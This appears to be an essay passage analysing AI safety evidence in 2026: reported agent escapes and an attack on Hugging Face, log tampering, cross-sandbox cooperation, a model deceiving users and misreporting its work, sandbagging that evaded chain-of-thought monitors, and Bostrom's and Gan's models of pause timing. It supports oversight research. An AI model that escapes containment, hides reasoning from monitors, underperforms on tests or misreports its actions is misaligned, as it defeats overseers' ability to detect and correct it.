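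Their cooperation is more worrying. Carlsmith suggests preventing AIs from coordinating, but hundreds of these agents found a way to cooperate even though OpenAI had put them in separate sandboxes. This also makes it harder to assume that a monitor will stay independent of the AI it watches. But the agents had similar tasks, so helping one another didn't conflict with their own instructions. A monitor told to report cheating would have had to ignore its task to join them.

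The incident is also awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect most risk to come from deployment and therefore consider the pace of laboratory research less important. The attack came from a model that no customer could use, so it had never had to prove itself trustworthy in a minor job. But the incident supports their case for defences outside the AI. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials involved and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

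Counting visible failures doesn't show how many are hidden, but investigators can sometimes estimate the total by having two teams search the same records separately. If each team finds ten incidents and eight are the same, the total is probably about 12 or 13, and they have found nearly all of them. If only two are the same, each team has found about a fifth of the incidents, so the total is nearer 50. This works only for incidents that either team could have found. A patient AI that had done nothing wrong yet would leave no incidents to find.

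The attempt to tamper with logs shows that an AI without a long-term plan may still try to hide what it has done. Developers can trust a clean log only if they keep it where the AI cannot change it.

### Did people respond?

OpenAI had earlier warnings besides the message board that one of its teams noticed in May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from tests. These small failures came before the larger one, as Hanson and Barak would expect, but the company did not prevent it.

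The company took the larger incident more seriously. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company called it a failure of alignment as much as of security, which is a better response than the excuse Yudkowsky and Soares predicted. The company planned to strengthen its research network, monitor its models' chains of thought more widely, change how it trains them and handle incidents through one central process.

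In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, wrote in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, and it later shelved a planned release. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident that it had additional safeguards.

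Those later incidents included the agent in training that reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's new measures had not prevented another escape, but the company had become better at noticing failures. Its monitor detected this one within minutes, whereas the signs before the Hugging Face attack had gone unheeded for weeks.

Three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at a single week in July, according to the full report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. Readers of the LessWrong copy criticised the terms on which OpenAI had let the investigators in, and one wanted investigators to have the same freedom as those who examine plane crashes. METR has asked for something similar. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants companies to log all such incidents and to find out what motives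 drove the worst ones and how training produced them. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

NASA did this kind of work after Apollo 1. Doing it for AI failures would also help settle whether early failures resemble later ones. If the agents attacked Hugging Face because training taught them to value a high score above everything else, developers could look for the same motive in models that have not yet misbehaved. But if investigators know only which security hole the agents used, they can do little more than close it.

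Governments may respond more slowly than companies. Yudkowsky and Soares compare warning shots to the COVID pandemic. Scientists still debate whether it began with a laboratory leak, but that possibility did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. They also mention the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States invaded Iraq, a largely unrelated country whose government some officials already wanted to overthrow. They conclude that a shock mostly helps people who have a plan ready, so anyone who wants a good response to an AI disaster has to prepare it in advance.

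In 2026 some people in the industry asked for such preparation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They argue from the prospect that AI will soon automate its own development, so they might have signed without the attack. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went to Washington that summer to show officials and lawmakers a new model, a reporter asked him whether Hugging Face had come up. He answered "Not really," according to Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*.

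## How long to test, and what other evidence to add

If the electricity company tests its new grid AI for another year, its customers wait another year for any improvements the AI would bring. If the AI would have prevented deadly power cuts during that year, people will die because of the delay.

Bostrom (2026) works out this trade-off for humanity as a whole in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, where the patient may die on the operating table but waiting is dangerous too. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes a superintelligence that turned out well could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, so that people would live another 1,400 years on average instead of 40. Launching it at once would therefore lengthen the average life unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97%.

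Safety research may make the operation less dangerous, so Bostrom asks how long to wait for it. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death today (1/40) and m₁ the risk after a successful launch (1/1400). If research removes a share g of the remaining AI risk each year, let r be −ln(1 − g). In his simplest model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is 19% and the best wait is about nine years. If research removes half each year, the threshold is 3.4% and the best wait is about four years. If it removes only a hundredth, the threshold is 69%, which is already above the starting risk, so under the model it is best to launch immediately. The AI would become safer too slowly to make up for the deaths during the wait.

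### Pausing once the AI exists

Bostrom expects the pace of research to vary. Before such an AI exists, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once it exists, they can probe the system itself and use its abilities to speed up their work, which he calls a "safety windfall". Progress later slows as they run out of easy problems. The table shows one of his eight scenarios, in which the pause begins now. The last column applies his assumed rates to a risk that starts at 20%.

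| Part of the pause | Assumed fall in risk per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Next five years | 5% | 8.1% |
| After that | 2% | Falls very slowly |

In this scenario, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best pause of zero for a starting risk of 1%, 3.6 months for 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. Each pause ends just as progress slows down. If 20 years of steady research come first and remove a tenth of the risk each year, the best pause is never longer than 3.6 months, because most of the risk has already gone.

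Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, it is even best to speed up development so that researchers reach the windfall sooner.

### Objections to the calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts people alive today but not future generations. He also doubts that many people would accept a large risk of extinction in exchange for a very long life. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to consent first, and Bostrom does not discuss consent.

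A reader of the online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Replying to a different reader, Bostrom writes that he would not endorse this moral view all things considered, but examines it because it may be one part of a better view. He also cautions in the paper that its analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

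Even people who accept his values need to know how fast the risk would fall, and he assumes those rates without measuring them. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan imagines a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below about 1%. The regulator also promises to delay no advance in AI by more than 12 months, since a longer delay might let a rival take the lead.

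In Gan's main scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without safety research, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. If they use all of the company's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months for all of them. The regulator can allow 30 months, which is the 18 months that development takes at full speed plus 12 months of delay. If research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, it takes about 34 months, so the regulator has to break one of the promises. His starting figures are the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

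Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of running the current one, and a pause stops only the first. People keep using current models during a pause, so if researchers learn nothing in that time, the pause only adds months of exposure to the second danger.

Rivals limit how long one company can wait. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates that a leader that pauses alone has about 12 months before a follower overtakes it. That result largely reflects the model's starting assumption that catching up takes 12 months. Bostrom puts current leads at a small number of months and lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, if a pause comes too early, people may think it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

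### When another month is worth its cost

Bostrom also adds safety tests to his model. An AI with an 80% risk of causing a catastrophe fails a test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% risk fails 10% of the time. Researchers run a new test whenever they have cut the risk by another fifth, because he thinks safety research produces better tests. On the schedule in the table, they would run tests after about two, seven and 20 months, and then not again until the seventh year.

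These tests improve the expected outcome in all eight scenarios. In one, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, because good results allow an earlier launch. In another, they lengthen it from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduce the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%.

But the model assumes that a dangerous AI fails tests in proportion to how dangerous it is. The patient AI in Bostrom's own *Superintelligence* would pass every test. To catch such an AI, the company needs different kinds of tests more than a longer series of the same kind.

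Suppose the grid AI has behaved safely for five years, which in the earlier example left a 5.9% chance that it was patient. A blackout would cost $20 billion, and each month of delay costs $100 million. A convincing fake opportunity to seize control would expose half of all patient AIs, but repeating it would expose only one in 20 of those that passed the first time. Inspecting the AI's internal workings would expose half of those that passed the first fake opportunity. Neither method flags a safe AI. The last two rows of the table assume the AI has already passed the first fake opportunity. All the figures are invented.

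| How the company spends the month | Chance of exposing a patient AI | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Watching more routine work | Almost none | Almost nothing |
| Trying the fake opportunity for the first time | 2.95% | $590 million |
| Repeating the fake opportunity | 0.15% | $30 million |
| Inspecting the AI's internal workings for the first time | 1.5% | $300 million |

Only the two new methods are worth $100 million. So the company should keep testing while it has promising methods it hasn't tried, then stop or use the time to develop another method.

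OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports this. While using the model, its staff found failures that the existing evaluations had missed and would probably have missed again if repeated. But nobody knows how likely a new method is to expose an AI that waits before turning dangerous, because there is no confirmed example to test it on.

### Inspecting activations

Activation classifiers look for information that a model's activations may contain but its answers leave out, much as Anthropic's detector did in the company's sleeper agents. Such a classifier might detect an AI deciding whether to hide its aims, even if the AI never wrote the decision down. Heidari and colleagues similarly detected signs that models recognized a test, though the models' answers hardly ever mentioned one.

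In 2026 OpenAI added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6's safeguards, mainly to detect people trying to use the model for cyberattacks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company has since begun to combine them with chain-of-thought monitoring to look for safety violations inside its own systems.

Success at detecting hackers would be weak evidence that the same method can detect an AI's concealed aims. Engineers have plenty of examples of people asking for help with an attack, but none of an AI that has waited years to seize power. They can train a classifier on models with planted aims, but it may learn to recognise traces of the planting instead of the aims themselves. An aim that doesn't affect an AI's current work may also leave no trace in its activations. The best time to inspect an AI that may be waiting would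 be during a fake opportunity to seize power, when it has a reason to think about its aim.

### Auditing models from outside

Auditors who did not build a model may check things its developer did not. If they have its weights and training data, they can search the data, as teams did in Anthropic's blind audit, or compare the finished model with copies saved earlier in training.

GPT-6 Astra shows why outside testers are useful. It did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's replay of coding work, but the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulated hacking exercises, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports. Someone who read only OpenAI's comparison would have thought Astra was safer in general.

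The institute's result is still only evidence about behaviour. It revealed that Astra was willing to exceed its instructions, which Astra did not conceal, but it cannot show whether the model has a hidden aim. To find that out, outsiders need the kind of access that the teams in Anthropic's audit had.

An audit after release can draw on months of real use, but by then the AI may already control something important. OpenAI has moved one check much earlier. It says that since Astra, a model has had to pass an alignment evaluation before the company's own staff may use it.

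Only one of the six rules for slowing AI that Gan compares, a ceiling on monthly risk, requires outside assessors to measure the danger itself. The other five only require them to check how a company uses its computers and models. No existing audit can show a regulator whether the monthly risk of losing control is 0.5% or 2%.

### Reading the chain of thought

An AI's chain of thought can show why it cooperates. A monitor, usually another AI, reads the reasoning and looks for signs of deception or forbidden plans. OpenAI now runs this monitoring whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, even though it takes a lot of computing power.

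But OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra leaves out more incriminating material, and when researchers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without them noticing. OpenAI decides how strict a model's safeguards should be partly by testing its abilities, so a model that hid its skills could end up with safeguards meant for a weaker one.

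OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It therefore thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, since a model cannot follow a difficult plan without writing it out.

That is reassuring about how an AI would plan an attack, but much less so about the years before it, because an AI needs hardly any reasoning to decide to do its job as usual for another day. The grid AI could have worked for five years without writing one suspicious line, and the monitor's first real chance to catch it might have come in January, when the AI had to work out how to lock out the operators.

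OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol overall. It still takes the trend seriously and says that developers need ways to audit alignment without relying on the chain of thought. If each new model leaves more out of its chain of thought, fewer suspicious passages could mean that the models have better aims or that they are better at hiding bad ones.

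A monitor is also useful only if somebody acts on its warnings. eWeek describes a rule under which OpenAI stops a process if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. On 20 September, an agent reached an outside chatbot during a training run, and the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. Either the rule did not yet cover that run, somebody wrongly cleared the alert, or nobody enforced the rule.

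### When results change a decision

Bostrom notes that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. In the example with the fake opportunity, the $590 million is worth nothing if the company would install the AI anyway.

OpenAI acted on test results twice in two months. In August 2026, its evaluations could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI then moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems, while many other tasks had to wait. It released Astra in September with stronger safeguards.

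The second decision went further, with OpenAI announcing on 28 September that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company had designed the model to handle more complex work with less human help. In tests it sometimes went ahead without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave users a false account of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it deceived users more than its predecessor did. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work.

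According to Mint, another improvement was that the model was less inclined to give up or cut corners when a task became hard. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions, as it had with its long-running model.

OpenAI's decision to scrap a new model is good evidence that ordinary tests can stop a release, and that a company will sometimes accept the setback. The company announced this a day before its annual developer conference. The setback was limited, though, since OpenAI had added two other models to its range the week before and said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

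GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped and misreported its work while OpenAI was testing it. This is weak evidence that tests would stop a patient AI, which would avoid such behavior during testing. If OpenAI now trains the model until it passes the same tests, it may get a more honest model or one that has learned what those tests check for. Keeping some tests out of the retraining could help OpenAI tell which it has.

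Shelving a release also protects only the public. Jain told CNBC that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. An unreleased model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so a model can do serious harm before it reaches that bar.

### Safety cases before training continues

Developers could be required to justify training runs as well as releases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases for deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to both deployment and development, including training.

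OpenAI set itself a similar condition in August 2026. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller ones, tested its safeguards and tried to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It restarted the run ten days later, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but still held back some smaller experiments.

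A safety case for training is harder to make than one for release because the model does not exist yet. The developer can show how smaller models behaved, but in a sharp left turn the larger model would differ from them in the ways that matter for safety. Much of the argument therefore has to be about containment. The developer would need evidence that the model cannot reach outside systems, that monitors would detect it if it did, and that someone would stop the run quickly.

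The September incident weakened two of those claims, because the agent got out and the run continued for hours after the alert. To make a convincing case for ending the pause that followed, the developer would have to explain why similar gaps are unlikely and show, perhaps through unannounced drills, that staff now respond to alerts within minutes. It should also state in advance which results would make it stop again. Otherwise it can respond to each failure by adding another safeguard and rewriting the argument, without ever concluding that it should stop.
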